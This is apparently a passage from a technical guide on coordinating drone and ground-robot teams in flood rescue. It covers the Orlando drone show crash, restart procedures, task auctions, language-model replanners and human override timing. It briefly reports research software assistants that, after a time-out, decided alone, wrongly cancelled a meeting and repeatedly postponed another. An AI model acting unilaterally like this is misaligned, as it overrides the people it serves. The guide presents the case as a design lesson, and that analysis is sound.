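The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones, but about five would not accept their launch data, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the fleet, removed two drones with faults and started the countdown. Every remaining drone showed green, but nobody had sent out the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they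 moved into their first picture. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who then needed open-heart surgery.

The NTSB's final report, from September 2026, emphasises the drones' positions more. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the centre of the show was about 5 metres off in the software, so the system gave drones the wrong flight paths and several crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators. A correction to the centre then reached only 498 of the 500 drones. It is unclear whether the other two were the ones the crew removed. If they were, the settings on the drones in the air matched one another but not the drones' real positions on the ground. The NTSB says the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the centre over the launch site, and notes that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person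 to check the settings.

The green lights evidently did not mean that a drone held the right flight path. A flood team can test for that directly if the base computes a short code from each new plan and every drone computes a code the same way from the copy it received. The software then blocks any drone whose code differs from the base's from starting. This check is worth doing even for six drones, because an update, like a stop order, can fail to reach one of them.

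Matching codes would not have caught the misplaced centre, because every copy could contain the same mistake. To catch it, someone has to compare the plan with the ground, for example by standing at a known street corner and checking where the map puts it. A small heading error causes a larger position error the farther a robot travels. If the flood team's map were rotated by 7 degrees around the base, a drone sent to a cell 4.5 km away would arrive about 550 metres from it.

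After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in the air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that 43 drones went out of control. The pilot may have been right by then, but the drones had launched simultaneously, so hundreds were in the air before anyone saw the error. The FAA later suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

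### Restarting in stages

A light show may need all its drones to rise together, but a search does not. The flood team could restart like this:

1. One drone rises to search height above its landing place and reports the wind and its position.
2. The relay drone takes off, since the ground robot in the concrete house can't receive orders without it.
3. The ground robots confirm that they have contact and a clear camera picture, and then move.
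4. The other four drones take off 30 seconds apart.

At full speed in still air, each drone is 450 metres away when the next one takes off. The last of the four waits 90 seconds longer than it would in a simultaneous launch, which matters little if it is on a roof with its motors off. Staggering the launches means that a mistake in the plan or unexpected wind will probably show up before most of the team has taken off.

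At each stage of the restart, the drones need a way to return to a safe state. The first drone should stay above its roof until the supervisor has seen its readings, because it can land there again within seconds. If something looks wrong at stage 4, the drones already under way need a safe state that the others are not occupying. The supervisor should therefore keep the old landing places reserved until the last drone has left.

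### Two robots and one alley

Starting robots at different times disrupts any plan that relies on a timetable. Suppose the two ground robots, A and B, have to pass in opposite directions through an alley that is 20 metres long and only wide enough for one of them. At 0.5 m/s, each takes 40 seconds to get through. The plan sends A in at 0 seconds, so that it is out at 40, and B in at 50.

After a pause, robot A has mud on its wheels and starts 30 seconds late, while B keeps to its timetable. When B enters the alley, A is only 10 metres in, and they meet ten seconds later. They collide unless they have sensors to detect each other, in which case both stop and end up in a *deadlock*, each waiting indefinitely for the other to clear the way.

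It is usually enough for the robots to use the alley in the planned order, even if the times change. Delaying every robot by the same amount would keep the timetable intact, but one robot with a stuck wheel would then hold up the whole team.

### How an action dependency graph keeps the order

An *action dependency graph*, which Hönig and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for any number of robots. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) sets out how it works:

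1. A planner gives each robot a path, made up of single moves, that avoids all the others.
2. The software turns every move into a point on a graph.
3. It draws an arrow from each of a robot's moves to that robot's next one, because a robot can't leave a place before it has arrived there.
4. Where two robots use the same place, it draws an arrow from the first robot's move out of that place to the second robot's move into it.
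5. During the mission, the robots report each move they finish. The software releases a move only when every move with an arrow leading to it is complete.

In the example, A starts in the street at the west end of the alley and leaves by the east end. B starts in a courtyard at the east end and comes out where A started.

| Move | The software releases it when |
|---|---|
| A1: A goes from the west street into the alley | at once |
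| A2: A goes from the alley into the east street | A1 is finished |
| B1: B goes from the courtyard into the alley | A2 is finished |
| B2: B goes from the alley into the west street | B1 and A1 are finished |

If A starts 30 seconds late, it leaves the alley at 70 seconds. The software releases B1 only then, so B gets through at 110 seconds instead of 90, and nobody has to calculate a new timetable. B2 doesn't need A1 as a condition, because B can't finish B1 unless A has already finished A1. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) points out that such graphs contain many redundant arrows, which increase the radio traffic and memory the graphs need.

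The graph guarantees that the robots complete the plan without colliding, however long any of them is delayed, provided that every delay ends. This works because the arrows never form a loop, so there is always an unfinished move that isn't waiting for another, and some robot can go. The original plan must not put two robots in one place at the same moment or make two swap places. It also must not send a ring of robots each into the next one's place at the same moment, because every robot would wait for the one in front.

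The guarantee is weaker in a flood than in a warehouse. If A breaks down in the alley, its delay never ends, and B waits in the courtyard until somebody changes the plan. The graph does not include boats, people or fallen bricks, so the robots still need their own sensors. The guarantee also depends on accurate reports. If A's position estimate is wrong and it reports that it has left the alley while it is still inside, the software sends B in. A lost report is safer because B only waits.

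Waiting also drains a drone's battery much faster than a ground robot's. If B were a drone hovering at one end of a narrow gap between buildings, even a finite delay could outlast its battery. And the graph describes only robots that are on their planned paths. If A withdrew to higher ground during the pause, it has to return to where it left its path before the old graph can be used again. Otherwise, the software needs a new plan.

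After a stop, the graph is a convenient part of the saved task state. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) labels each move as staged, in progress or completed. Only moves in progress need a decision about whether the robot should finish the move or go back.

### Changing the order after a long delay

Keeping the planned order wastes time when the first robot is very late. If A needs ten minutes to free its wheels, B enters the alley at 640 seconds and leaves it at 680. If B had gone first, it would have left the alley at 90 seconds.

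In the 2020 paper, the software can reverse such an order while the robots are working. But reversing an arrow can create a loop. In this example, A is stuck in the west street, where B has to come out. If B goes first, A can't enter until B has left the alley, and B can't leave until A has moved, so the software would have created a deadlock. If A had stopped in a side street, B could pass, and the reversal would be safe.

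The flood team's software should therefore reverse an order only if the graph stays free of loops. According to *CREST* (2026), a paper on robots that rearrange warehouse shelves, moves made from a loop-free graph cause no collisions if they follow the order set by its arrows. The reversal should also save time. Suppose A is in the side street. If it is 30 seconds late, keeping the order gets both robots through by 110 seconds, while letting B go first takes until 130 seconds. Reversing the order saves time only once A is more than 50 seconds late. If A is ten minutes late, reversing the order gets both through by 640 seconds instead of 680, and B is free to work almost ten minutes sooner.

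These calculations depend on knowing how late A will be. *Should I Replan?* (2026) uses a graph of estimated start and finish times for every move, updates the later ones whenever a robot finishes something, and trains software to recognise when making a new plan is worthwhile. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) tries to improve the estimates. Planners typically assume that robots accelerate instantly and carry out every move perfectly, so this method predicts how they will really move and uses the predictions to choose the order. Movement is harder to predict in mud than on a warehouse floor, so a flood team should be wary of a two-minute estimate for a stuck wheel.

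Another approach needs no estimate. *BTPG-max* (2025) identifies pairs of moves that are safe in either order, so whichever robot arrives first can go first. The paper also reviews older repairs, including one that finds new timings while keeping every robot on its original path. That method handles a single delay well but struggles with several, which is a serious weakness after a whole-team stop, when every robot may be late by a different amount. With two ground robots, the supervisor can look at the map and choose which goes first, but the software becomes more useful as the team grows. None of these reorderings helps if A never moves again, because another robot must then take over A's task.

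### Automatic or human-approved restart

Some restarts don't need human approval. A ground robot that stops when someone walks in front of it can continue a few seconds after the person has gone, because the robot can measure the reason for the stop, the pause is short, and nothing else has changed. Asking the supervisor to approve dozens of these restarts would probably teach them to press "yes" without looking.

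A person should approve a restart after a human order to stop, a whole-team stop, an impact or a lost link, or when the robots have new plans. In these cases, the reason for the stop may be something no sensor measures. The delay is often acceptable. By the earlier figures, pausing all six drones for one minute loses 0.2 units, so a one-minute check is worthwhile if it prevents a 20-unit accident more than once in 100 restarts. If there is a voice in the attic, the minute loses 2 units, and the check must prevent such an accident more than once in 10 restarts. In that case, the supervisor should approve the drone for the attic first and check the rest while it flies.

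Approval can fail as a safeguard when it relies on poor information. The pilot in Orlando, who had worked on about 300 shows, later told investigators that another 5 to 10 minutes and one more run through his checklist might have changed the outcome. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and independent verification of the settings. A second pilot looking at the same green lights would have missed the same errors, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the plan codes or a measured point on the ground.

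People also override a robot's automatic stop or return when it is justified. In December 2025, a British drone searching for a missing person at night began an automatic return because its battery was low. The AAIB (2026) records that someone cancelled the return and flew the drone manually, and that it later had a collision. The low battery may not have contributed to the collision, and the record relies largely on the operator's account. Still, a supervisor who wants to find someone is under pressure to accept another risk.

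If the supervisor doesn't answer a request to restart, the robots should stay stopped. This is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. At level six, the team would restart unless the supervisor objected in time, even if the supervisor was too busy to respond. Waiting for an answer delays the rescue, so after perhaps 30 seconds the request should also go to the incident commander.

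A drone that has landed on a roof and lost contact should normally stay there, since it uses little charge and can't detect whether the helicopter is still overhead. The EU regulation is stricter for the machines it covers, which must not be able to operate when remote supervision is inactive. Rising water might justify a ground robot moving after it loses contact, but only if the supervisor approved that move before the link failed.

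## Reassigning tasks by automatic replanning

When a robot stays stopped, its task can wait or move to another robot. Moving the task helps only if whatever stopped the first robot doesn't also prevent others from doing the task. If the airspace over a search cell is closed for a helicopter, no other drone can search that cell either. But if a drone is stuck on a roof inside the closed airspace and its half-searched cell is just outside, another drone could finish the search.

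### Waiting or moving the task

The half-searched cell needs 3 more minutes of searching. The nearest working drone is 1.8 km away and has one cell of its own left. It needs 2 minutes in still air to fly there, 3 to finish the cell and 2 to fly back. Moving the task therefore delays the half-searched cell by 2 minutes and the other drone's own cell by 7, a total of 9. Waiting delays only the half-searched cell, by the rest of the pause. If both cells matter equally, the task should move when more than 9 minutes of the pause remain.

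That threshold falls to 2 minutes if the other drone has nothing left to search. It falls to 2.7 minutes if someone has heard a voice in the half-searched cell and a minute's delay there counts ten times as much. It rises to 15 minutes if the saved record doesn't show which half the stopped drone covered, because the other drone must then search the whole cell.

The hard part is forecasting how long the pause will last. If the aircrew expects to need 5 minutes, the supervisor should wait. But if the lift then takes 30, the task is delayed by 30 minutes instead of 9. The opposite mistake adds less delay here. If the supervisor moves the task because of a 30-minute forecast and the helicopter leaves after 5, the delay is 9 minutes instead of 5.

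Now suppose that four lifts in five take 5 minutes and the fifth takes 30. The average pause is 10 minutes, so moving the task at once is slightly better than waiting for the helicopter to leave. An even better option is to wait 5 minutes and move the task only if the helicopter is still there. This loses 5 minutes in four cases out of five and 14 in the other, or 6.8 on average. A supervisor who can't forecast a pause well can instead set a deadline for moving the task.

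### An auction along a canal

If several robots drop out, the software has to assign each task to one of the others. In an auction, every robot calculates how much of a resource, such as time or energy, a task would take and sends the figure as a bid. The robot with the lowest bid gets the task.

In this example, the west drone is at 0 m along a canal and the east drone is at 1,000 m. Three cells, at 250, 600 and 900 m, have lost their drones. A drone's bid for a cell is the distance that cell would add to the drone's route, ignoring the flight home. In each round, the drone with the lowest bid wins one cell.

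| Round | Cell at 250 m | Cell at 600 m | Cell at 900 m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west 250, east 750 | west 600, east 400 | west 900, east 100 | east takes 900 |
| 2 | west 250, east 650 | west 600, east 300 | taken | west takes 250 |
| 3 | taken | west 350, east 300 | taken | east takes 600 |

Together, the drones fly 650 m, which is the shortest possible total.

Now the incident commander closes the stretch from 700 to 800 m. The east drone can't reach the cell at 600 m, so the west drone has to take it, and the total rises to 700 m. But if the drones calculate their bids from the map positions alone, the east drone still wins, with a bid of 300 m against the west drone's 350 m. It flies to the edge of the closed stretch and hovers there, and the cell stays unsearched. The rule for choosing the winner worked correctly, but the east drone's bid was wrong because it ignored the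 closure. If the east drone could fly around the closed stretch, its bid would have to include the detour, and it would lose if the detour added more than 50 m.

Even with correct bids, assigning one task at a time can give a poor result. With the drones at 1,000 and 1,300 m and the cells at 0 and 1,140 m, the drone at 1,000 m wins the cell at 1,140 m with a bid of 140 m against 160 m. It then also wins the cell at 0 m, because it would fly 1,140 m from there and the other drone would fly 1,300 m. The total is 1,280 m. If the first drone had taken the cell at 0 m and the second the cell at 1,140 m, they would have flown 1,160 m in total.

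### Auctions without an auctioneer

If a computer at the base collects these bids and announces the winner, a drone that has lost contact with the base can't take part. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, presented a method that needs no auctioneer, the *consensus-based bundle algorithm*. Each robot first builds its own ordered list of tasks, called a *bundle*, by repeatedly adding the task that suits it best. The robots then exchange bundles and bids with their neighbours, and all apply the same rules to settle who keeps which task.

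On the open canal, both drones begin by listing all three cells. The west drone bids 250 m for the cell at 250, then 350 for the one at 600 and 300 for the one at 900. The east drone bids 100 m for the cell at 900, then 300 for 600 and 350 for 250. One exchange of bids gives the same result as the three-round auction. (The published algorithm uses rewards, so the highest bid wins, but the procedure is the same.)

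The west drone's bid for the cell at 900 m assumed that the drone would start from the cell at 600 m. Once it loses that cell, the true distance is 650 m. A robot that loses a task therefore also drops every task it added afterwards, and the robots bid on those tasks again.

O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Allocation Approaches for Coordinated Exploration of Subterranean Environments*, note that the algorithm guarantees at least half the reward of the best possible assignment. But the guarantee applies to missions whose tasks and robots are known and fixed beforehand. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a main difficulty for such methods. Emergencies produce many such tasks. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*,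 extended a version in which the robots needn't all exchange bids at the same moment, which suits real radio links better.

If lost contact splits the team into groups, each group can still agree on its own assignments, but two groups may take the same task. On the canal, drones that lose contact before they exchange bids would each set out to search all three cells. Unless they regained contact on the way, they would fly a total of 1,650 m instead of 650 m and search every cell twice.

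Radio links can also lose some messages without failing completely. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots visiting ten targets in each of 300 layouts. They varied the maximum bundle length from 1 task to 12. With perfect communication, longer bundles reduced the team's total travel by 19% to 32%, depending on the algorithm. But longer bundles also gave more of the work to fewer robots, so the longest route grew by 46% to 94%.

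When the simulation lost a quarter of all messages, the bundle length with the least total travel fell from 12 to 2 for two of the three algorithms. Teams that kept bundles of 12 travelled 14% farther with one algorithm and 7% farther with the other, and their longest routes were 30% and 42% longer, respectively. Lott and Honary suggest that lost messages leave robots with out-of-date claims on tasks, and that longer bundles contain more of these claims. Long bundles still gave the least total travel with the third algorithm, in which each robot predicts what the rest of the team will do.

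For all three algorithms, the longest route was shortest with a limit of one task, with or without message loss. The flood team should probably use a limit of one or two, because the last cell searched may have someone in it. The simulated messages were lost separately, though, so interference that blocks all messages across the site for ten seconds might have a different effect.

### Replanning for the whole team

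*Full replanning* discards the old assignment and looks for the best one for all the robots together. In the two-cell example, it would find the 1,160 m plan that the auction missed.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of drones and cells. Two drones can divide and order three cells in 24 ways. After the whole-team stop 15 minutes into the flood search, five drones are searching and 14 cells are unfinished, so there are about 270 trillion ways. Good software rules out most of these without examining them, but it may not find the best plan in the time available. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control*, note that search robots constantly gather new information, so the software has to solve the problem repeatedly. They propose two levels of planning, modelled on an incident commander who directs rescuers but leaves quick decisions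 to them. In simulations, their approach improved both the search and the computing time.

| | Auction with an auctioneer | Consensus-based bundles | Full replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software calculates | each robot's cost for each task, round by round | each robot's own bundle, then who keeps each task | all the robots' routes together |
| What the radio must carry | the tasks, every bid and every result | bundles and bids between neighbours | every robot's position, charge and progress, and the new plan |
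| If the team is split | robots out of the auctioneer's reach get no new tasks | each group carries on, and two groups may take the same task | robots out of reach follow the old plan, while the new one may give their tasks away |

### The CSIRO team's underground robots

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adapted the bundle algorithm for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team had one operator and an hour to find objects, such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors, in an unfamiliar underground course. Rock and concrete often cut off radio contact. In the 2021 final, the CSIRO team used the allocation system on four ground robots, while its two drones explored independently. The team tied for the most points.

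Most tasks were places to explore at the edge of a robot's map of passable ground. The robots shared their maps, so any of them could continue exploration that another had left unfinished (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*). In an example from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the operator sent one robot home and another immediately took the tasks the first had released.

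A robot's bid was the amount a task would add to the value of its bundle. A task with a basic reward c was worth c × λ^t if the robot expected to finish it after time t, where λ is between 0 and 1. For example, if c is 100 and λ is 0.9 per minute, an idle robot that can finish the task in 5 minutes bids 59. A robot at the same spot that must first do 3 minutes of other work there bids 43. The team originally wanted to give larger spaces higher rewards but dropped the idea because it drew robots out of narrow tunnels and into open areas.

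Robots that came back into contact often had different records of the same task. O'Brien and colleagues settled these conflicts with four rules, in order of priority:

1. If either record shows that the task is over, it is over.
2. Otherwise, the operator's most recent assignment stands.
3. Otherwise, if two robots claim the task, the higher bid wins.
4. Otherwise, the most recent change stands.

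The fourth rule makes the robots' records agree, but the agreed record may be wrong. Suppose robot A's record shows that robot B is exploring a tunnel, and robot C arrives with a record that shows the tunnel as unassigned. Either B has given up the tunnel or C never received the message that B had taken it, and the two records don't show which. If the rule picks the wrong record, two robots may explore the same tunnel, which wastes time but does little harm.

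The first rule could do more harm in a flood. If a drone wrongly reports a cell as finished, the report overrides every other record, and no drone will bid on that cell again. The supervisor should therefore be able to put a cell marked finished back on the list as a new task.

The system temporarily blocked tasks that a robot had tried and failed to complete. After f failures, the block lasted 30 × 2^f seconds, which is one minute after the first failure and 16 minutes after the fifth. This stops robots from spending the whole mission at one impassable doorway but still lets them try again later. In the flood, a boat crew might clear the doorway a minute after the fifth failure, so the supervisor needs a way to lift the block early.

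*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* reports a real mistake like the one in the canal example. The team's drones chose where to explore by straight-line distance, ignoring any walls in between. This caused little trouble because the flights were short.

The CSIRO operator could also draw regions on the map that changed the value of tasks, for example to keep robots out of a dangerous area. Robinson and colleagues describe one type of region that affects the tasks inside it and another that affects any path through it. On the canal, the supervisor would have to use the second type, because there is no cell between 700 and 800 m and the first type would change nothing.

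Other field tests have used auctions. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes another team in the DARPA contest, whose robots were so often out of contact that each ran an auction internally to avoid choosing the same goals as the others. *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) reports an auction system for drones in a real mine, and notes that very few published studies have tested task allocation by robot teams in working mines.

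### Repairing a plan or replacing it

When a drone drops out, the software can repair the plan by moving only that drone's tasks, or replace the plan, which may change what every drone does. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots that replan too often keep leaving tasks unfinished, while robots that never replan ignore important changes.

The CSIRO team mostly chose repair. In the original bundle algorithm, a robot that loses one task may have to drop several others, including the one it is working on. The CSIRO robots kept those tasks and recalculated the bids. This gave up the guarantee of half the best possible reward, which didn't cover a changing mission anyway. A robot with a full bundle could swap only its last task for a better one, and only if the swap improved the bundle by more than a small threshold. This threshold provides hysteresis, as with the gust limits. Without it, two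 drones at similar distances from a cell could pass it back and forth as the wind changed.

Replacing a plan also creates work for people. In the example with two cells, the better plan saves 120 m, or 8 seconds of flight. If the drones have already set off, the supervisor has to check the new plan, and a boat crew waiting for pictures from one drone has to look for them from another. That will probably take longer than the 8 seconds saved.

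Robinson and colleagues found that operators trusted the CSIRO robots more after watching them work, but could not always understand what the robots were doing, even after successful missions. The study doesn't show how much of this confusion came from changes of plan, though frequent changes probably didn't help. A flood team could ignore any replacement that saves less than a minute, show the reason for each change, and avoid reassigning tasks that a ground crew is relying on, unless those tasks have become unsafe.

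A whole-team stop is the best time to replace the plan. The drones have different amounts of charge left and boat crews may have searched some of the cells, so keeping the old plan can be wasteful, as it may have been in the boat simulations. A new plan would not interrupt any task, and the supervisor has to approve the restart anyway.

### Language models as replanners

A language model can also reassign tasks. The software gives it a written description of the robots, the unfinished tasks and what has gone wrong, and the model writes a new plan. It can use information that nobody has put into numbers, such as a crew's report that a stairwell is full of smoke.

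*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) presents a system of this kind for mixed teams. It compares eight language models on 22 scenarios, including a fire rescue, and reports high success rates in simulation and with real robots. However, its replanning aims to complete the whole task after a failure. The paper leaves failures that no plan can fix, and how to choose which part of a task to save, to future work. A flood team without enough battery to cover the remaining cells would have to make that choice.

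The results are worse when robots have to work closely together. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), robots had to find an object and carry it together. A large language model received an update every 20 steps and gave each robot its next action. Its instructions for the search were sensible, but it failed the task entirely because it could not coordinate the robots carrying the object, a problem that more time would not have solved. The paper's own method, which uses a much smaller model, completed 60% of the tasks under a strict constraint.

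Replanning seems to work better for a single robot. *LERa* (2025) describes a system that sends a camera image to a model whenever an action fails, and the model generates a new plan. The system succeeded in 15 of 18 trials, a failure rate of 17%. With so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 4% to 41%.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) observes that language-model planners often succeed at tasks that need one skill, such as grasping, but are less reliable at tasks that need several in a row. This is to be expected, because each step adds another chance of error. If a model gets each of ten reassignments right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Newer models than those in the 2025 trials probably make fewer errors, but a rescue service would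 still have to check their plans.

Several existing checks rely on a person. In KnowNo, one method the 2026 paper describes, the model proposes several actions and narrows them down. The robot carries out the action if only one is left and asks for help if there are more. This works only if the robot's software detects when its output is uncertain. The paper's alternative is a button that lets the user demand a new plan. That suits a service robot with someone beside it, but a supervisor with eight robots will not see every mistake in time.

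A flood team therefore also needs an automatic check before any drone moves. A short program can confirm that:

- every unfinished cell has exactly one drone
- each drone has enough charge to finish its cells and fly home against the wind
- no route enters closed airspace
- no two drones share a height band or a landing place

On the canal, this program would reject any plan that sent the east drone through the closed stretch to the cell at 600 m. If the model's second plan also fails the check, the software can assign the tasks by auction instead. The program would not reject a plan that follows every rule but sends the nearest drone away from the voice in the attic, so the supervisor should still check what happens to the most urgent tasks.

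Until models make fewer mistakes, it may be safer to let them interpret reports but assign tasks by auction. If a boat crew radios that a crane has swung across the canal near the bridge, the model could mark the stretch from 700 to 800 m as closed. The supervisor would confirm the mark on the map, and the drones would then bid using distances that account for the closure.

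## Taking over by hand and handing control back

An auction can assign a drone to cell 20 just as a boat crew radios that someone is shouting from an attic in cell 7. The supervisor then has to change the assignment, and has seven ways to do it.

| Override | Example in the flood | What the supervisor has to do | What the radio has to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Reject the flight to cell 20 | Read one proposal and answer in time | One short message each way |
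| New priority | Search houses with attics first | Know what matters most | One short message to every robot |
| Forbidden area | Close the air above the rescue boats | Draw the area correctly on a current map | The outline, to every robot that could enter |
| Reassignment | Give cell 7 to drone 3 | Know which drone is near and has enough charge | One short message to each robot affected |
| Waypoint | Send drone 3 to a point outside the attic | Check the route and the height | A position, then progress reports |
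| Remote driving | Fly drone 3 along the windows | Watch one picture without a break | Live video and steering commands, with little delay |
| Stop | Halt drone 3, or all eight robots | Decide and press once | One short message, repeated until the robots confirm |

The list runs from the lightest override to the heaviest, but heavier overrides don't always take more effort. A stop interrupts all useful work, yet it is about the easiest order to give and send. Remote driving demands the most of both the operator and the communications link.

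*Collaborative Tools for Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots* (Bruemmer and Walton, 2003) describes how robots at a US national laboratory in Idaho exchanged commands and short reports over a 9,600-baud link, which carries roughly 9,600 bits a second. Radios that slow could reach up to 60 miles. A video stream of 2 million bits a second, a modest rate today, needs about 200 times that capacity. If the link becomes too slow for video, a flood supervisor can therefore lose the ability to steer a drone by hand but still send it to a waypoint.

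A supervisor can change a robot's route without drawing a new one by changing the robot's priorities. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes an interface in which the user mixes three colours that stand for travelling quickly, stealthily or efficiently, and the software finds a matching path in under two seconds. The user can also pause the robot at any time and choose another route.

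It usually makes sense to choose the lightest override that will work. The 2026 study *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* offers some support. Participants used a helper robot to herd a swarm whose members they couldn't control directly, and they performed better, with less workload, when they chose from ready-made manoeuvres than when they drove the helper themselves. The method still needs testing on physical robots. The supervisor will also sometimes have to fly a drone by hand, because no ready-made manoeuvre covers a task as specific as looking behind a particular curtain.

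A robot can keep some automatic protection while a person drives it remotely. The Idaho robots had four modes. In *teleoperation*, the person controlled every movement, and the robot acted on its own only to stop if the link failed. In *safe mode*, the person still steered, but the robot rejected commands that would make it hit something or tip over. In *shared control*, the robot chose its own path to a nearby goal, and in *full autonomy* it needed only a task, such as searching an area.

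Safe mode is a sensible default near an attic window, but the robot's protection can be wrong. The army robots in the 2014 field trial mistook blades of grass for obstacles, and a person would have had to overrule them to get them across. Bruemmer and Walton recognise that users come to rely on the protection but sometimes have to override it. Losing track of which mode the robot is in can be catastrophic. The display should show which protections are off for as long as they are off.

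### How long should a robot wait for an answer?

Software can also prompt a person to intervene. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system for disaster convoys that tracks the risk to each part of a mission and may request help when the risk exceeds a limit set by the user. Such a limit doesn't determine what the robot should do if nobody responds.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes problems with transferring control between people and the software assistants that managed the researchers' own group meetings in 2000. The first version could wait indefinitely for its user to answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant made the decision itself. After one such time-out, an assistant wrongly cancelled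 the group's weekly meeting. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it did not account for the inconvenience to the other attendees.

Their remedy was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that sets out who decides, for how long, and what happens next. They write H for the human, A for the software agent and D for an action that buys time. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes for an answer, then let the agent decide". HDA means "ask the human, buy some time if there is no answer, then let the agent decide". The best sequence depends on how good each party's decisions are, how soon the person is likely to answer, how harmful the delay is and how harmful it is to buy time.

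A simple case of their model gives a waiting limit. Suppose a drone has filmed a shape on a roof and requested a decision from its supervisor on whether to stay or fly on. Let λ be the rate at which answers arrive, so the chance of one in the next second is about λ. Let B be the extra value of the supervisor's decision over the software's. Suppose also that waiting does more harm the longer it lasts, because the hovering drone uses up its spare charge first and then the charge it needs for other cells. After t seconds, each further second reduces the mission's value by kt.

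Waiting one more second then gains λB on average and costs kt. It is worth waiting while the gain is larger, so the drone should stop waiting when the two are equal:

t = λB / k.

If the supervisor takes a minute to answer on average (λ = 1/60), B is 30 units and k is 0.01, the limit is 50 seconds. The next table compares other limits for the same λ, B and k.

| Longest wait | Chance of an answer in time | Average gain over deciding at once |
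|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 s | 28% | 6.9 |
| 50 s | 57% | 9.6 |
| 2 min | 86% | 4.6 |
| 5 min | 99% | −4.7 |
| No limit | 100% | −6.0 |

With these numbers, a drone that waits however long it takes for an answer does worse than one that never asks, even though waiting always gets it the better decision.

The limit also depends on what the supervisor is doing. If they are flying another drone by hand and take five minutes to answer on average, the limit falls from 50 seconds to 10, because a long wait is less likely to get a reply.

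The formula gives a useful time limit only if the harm from delay accelerates. If every second of delay does the same harm, the comparison between waiting and deciding never changes, and the drone should either decide at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a constant chance of an answer. In a flood that chance isn't constant, because continued silence makes it more likely that the request was lost. If one request in ten never reaches the supervisor, the 50-second limit drops to about 41 seconds.

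A drone can often gain time by landing. If waiting on a roof cuts k to a fifth, the limit rises to 250 seconds and the average gain to 22.9 units, before subtracting any loss from landing. Landing is then worthwhile if that loss is less than about 13 units. Scerri and colleagues found that, in the case they worked out, gaining time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate. Extra time makes little difference if the supervisor nearly always answers within seconds or has left the desk. Their later software assistants could not postpone a meeting more than three times, and a drone should have a similar cap on delays.

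The users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions in particular situations. For example, a user could bar the assistant from deciding alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. A rescue service could bar a ground robot from deciding on its own to enter a house, regardless of the formula's result. The service should probably rely on such bans for anything serious, since nobody can measure B in an emergency, and the assistants' model assumed that the user's answer was always right.

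### Never, after a timer, or at once

SAMI, the planning language used for Farinelli and colleagues' robotic boats, offers a simpler version of this choice. The designer of a plan can specify that the software never makes a given decision, makes it when a timer runs out, or makes it at once without consulting the operator. The designer can also specify whether the software informs the operator.

These settings correspond to an unlimited wait, a limited wait and no wait. "Never" is right when a bad automatic decision could kill someone. If B is 3,000 units instead of 30, the limit becomes 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, which is longer than any drone can stay up. A request to restart after a whole-team stop belongs under "Never". "At once" suits dangers that develop faster than a person can react, such as a wall two seconds ahead. The timer is for questions in between, like the shape on the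 roof.

Someone chooses such settings before the mission, so they don't adjust when the supervisor gets busier. A 50-second timer becomes too long as soon as the supervisor takes the controls of another drone. A "busy" button that shortens every timer would be a crude but useful correction, and the software could also shorten them automatically whenever the supervisor starts to drive a robot remotely.

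### Orders that come too soon

An order can also do harm if it arrives before the robots have finished responding to the last one. This happens in a *swarm*, a large group of simple robots that follow their neighbours instead of individual plans. Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while *neglect benevolence*, and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* defines it formally.

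In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find targets. Each robot misread the ordered direction by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Every new order brought the errors back. The robots also had to stay together, since a target counted only when six or more detected it at once.

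Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Orders given | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
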